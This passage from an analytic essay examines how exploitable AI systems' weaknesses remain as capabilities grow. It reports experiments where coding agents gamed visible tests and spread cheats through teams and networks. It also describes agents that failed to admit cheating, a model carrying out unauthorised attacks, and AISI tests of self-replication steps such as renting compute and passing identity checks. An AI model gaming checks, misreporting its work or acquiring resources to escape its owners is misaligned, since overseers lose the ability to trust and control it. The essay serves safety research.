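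Agents working in teams could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic system labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The figures below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna but come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
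| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

In the first round of one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

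The agents may have treated the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission to copy it, and they often gave that acceptance as their reason. But they could also learn from an earlier cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. That would explain why, in another experiment, most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic system had labelled it as rejected.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% instead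 of 30% after three rounds.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In one team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

An attacker might therefore need to get only one bad piece of work accepted into a shared record. The experiments probably overstate how easily cheating would spread in ordinary work, because no one could pass the faulty tests honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. On the next problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

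Each team used a single model, so the results don't show whether a mixed team would have resisted better. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. In the paper's experiments, cheating spread from small open models to stronger commercial ones through code, shared memory and written plans. On hard tasks, cheating could become more common as agents passed the work along, because the code picked up more persuasive justifications.

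Some models were much less susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. That may reflect its training, but not every Anthropic model is as resistant. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Running identical copies also helps the defender. Once a developer finds a repair, it can update every copy it hosts faster than a bank could retrain all its employees.

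### Limited learning after release

Because a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, an agent keeps a lesson from one conversation to the next only if someone saves it. A fraudster whose trick fails might therefore succeed by trying it again on a fresh copy.

Vaid's experiments include a small test of whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would go on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% did, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. Forgetting was useful here because the agents lost a bad habit. They might lose a lesson about how to recognise a fraud in the same way, though an agent trying to pass on such a lesson would presumably write better notes.

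Better memory and faster retraining should reduce this weakness. Dziemian and colleagues gave companies the successful attacks on their own models, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. If companies routinely use such attacks to fix their models, an attack that works on one customer's agent could help protect everyone else's. AISI points out that this doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies that other people hold.

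Retraining also takes time, and the Go experiments suggest that it may block the known trick while leaving close variations open.

### Dependence on chips, power, money and people

An AI system needs chips, electricity, people to maintain the hardware, and money to fund it all. Exploiting this dependence, unlike the other weaknesses, doesn't require deceiving the system. The owner can switch off the machines, and a government can restrict who may use a model. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported in mid-2026 that restrictions on Claude Fable 5 had ended and that OpenAI was limiting the release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were working with the US government on a process for future releases.

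The dependence would weaken if a system could obtain its own resources. AISI tests for this with simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computing power and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

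The models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But those models are more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network, so current systems are probably much more capable.

A system that could rent machines would still need chips, but would no longer depend on a single owner for them. People would also find it harder to switch off a system that hospitals or banks relied on, even if they still could. The system's dependence on chips could therefore become harder to exploit even if it gained no new ability.

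### Are more capable systems harder to exploit?

More capable models tended to be slightly more robust against attack, according to Davies. AISI compared models' scores on the science questions in GPQA with how well they resisted attacks in an earlier public contest, and found that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). This effect was tiny compared with the fortyfold difference in the effort AISI needed to break the two leading systems, which Davies credits to companies' deliberate investment in defences.

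Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models in their competition and the easiest to attack.

Cheating also did not decline steadily across three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity runs. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI's researchers saw no link between cheating and capability and suspect that training methods are responsible. GPT-6 Astra was stronger than its predecessors but behaved worse, carrying out unauthorised attacks. Some newer models did better in Gray Swan's results, but of two Gemini 4 models released within a week of each other, one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

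None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. Companies differ in how much they spend on safety as well as in how capable their models are, and one can hide the effect of the other. If all the models compared are near the frontier, their capabilities may differ too little for any effect on robustness to show. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, most models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which removed one of the main ways a capable model might notice that something was wrong.

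A better experiment would be to train several models of different sizes on the same data with the same safety methods, then give attackers equal time on each. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the conclusion that greater capability has not made systems robust by itself and that investment in defences has made a large difference.

### Can a system repair itself?

A capable system might find its own flaws before anyone else does. The strongest evidence is that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over AISI's hardest simulated company network (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had already been through a threat analysis and a security review. The models could presumably search a harness for badly set permissions in the same way and write the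 repairs.

Repairing the model itself is harder. A programmer can fix a faulty permission by changing a line of code and check that the fix works. No single line makes a neural network obey hostile emails, so someone has to retrain it on examples and hope that it learns the general rule, which KataGo failed to do after several attempts.

Whether self-repair works may depend on whether the system can recognise the flaw when it looks for it. KataGo couldn't, since it still misjudged the ring after searching a billion positions. Cheating seems easier for a system to recognise. GPT-5.6 Luna approved only 1 of 172 cheats when Vaid used it as a reviewer, although agents running on the same model often cheated. A developer could use that ability, for example by having one copy of the model check another's work before anyone accepts it.

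Agents are less reliable when describing or judging their own behaviour. CyberScoop reports that models in AISI's tests failed to acknowledge their cheating and that fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. An agent that has learned to satisfy checks instead of solving the underlying problem might also repair itself in a way that only looks successful. Separate reviewers and hidden tests would reduce this risk, but a reviewer that is a copy of the same model might share its blind spots.

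Better AI also helps the attacker. A rival with an equally capable system could search for flaws just as quickly and would need to find only one that the defender had missed.

### How a short crossing changes the value of a weakness

A weakness is useful only from when someone has learned to exploit it until it disappears. Suppose a flaw lasts throughout the crossing of the human range and takes six months to find and prepare to use.

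| Crossing time | Time left to use the flaw | Share of the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 90% |
| 2 years | 18 months | 75% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | none | 0% |

If finding a weakness takes six months, shortening the crossing from two years to one cuts the time left to use it by two-thirds, from 18 months to six. Actual search times vary widely. KataGo's flaw went unnoticed for three years, mainly because nobody had searched in the right way, but the attacker that found it could have been trained in 11 days on 200 chips. If AI speeds up the search as much as the crossing, the weakness can be used for the same share of the crossing.

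A flaw can persist after a system reaches the top of the human range, as KataGo also shows, but not every flaw lasts that long. A mistake peculiar to one model may disappear when the next version replaces that model a few months later, whereas a flaw that comes from the training method is likely to carry over.

Fraudsters can exploit an AI system's weaknesses even if AI passes through the human range quickly, because a trick needs to work only once and each new release gives them something new to try. Those responsible for a system who are counting on a flaw to stop it in an emergency are in a worse position. They would have to know about the flaw in advance, keep others from discovering it and be confident it still worked on the latest version. Testing it too openly could lead someone to repair it.

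Defences only need to delay misuse, which makes the defender's job easier. AISI estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If the closed models resist misuse during that period, hospitals, banks and software companies can use them to repair their own systems before criminals get an open model with similar abilities. If AI progress doubled in speed and open models stayed the same number of months behind, defenders would have the same amount of time, but they would have to prepare for models that arrived sooner and improved more between releases.

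Dependence on hardware may be the weakness most likely to remain if AI passes quickly through the human range of ability. Even an intelligence explosion driven only by better software would leave the system dependent on its chips. To use that dependence, its owners would have to keep control of the machines and notice in time that they needed to switch them off, but they wouldn't have to discover a trick.
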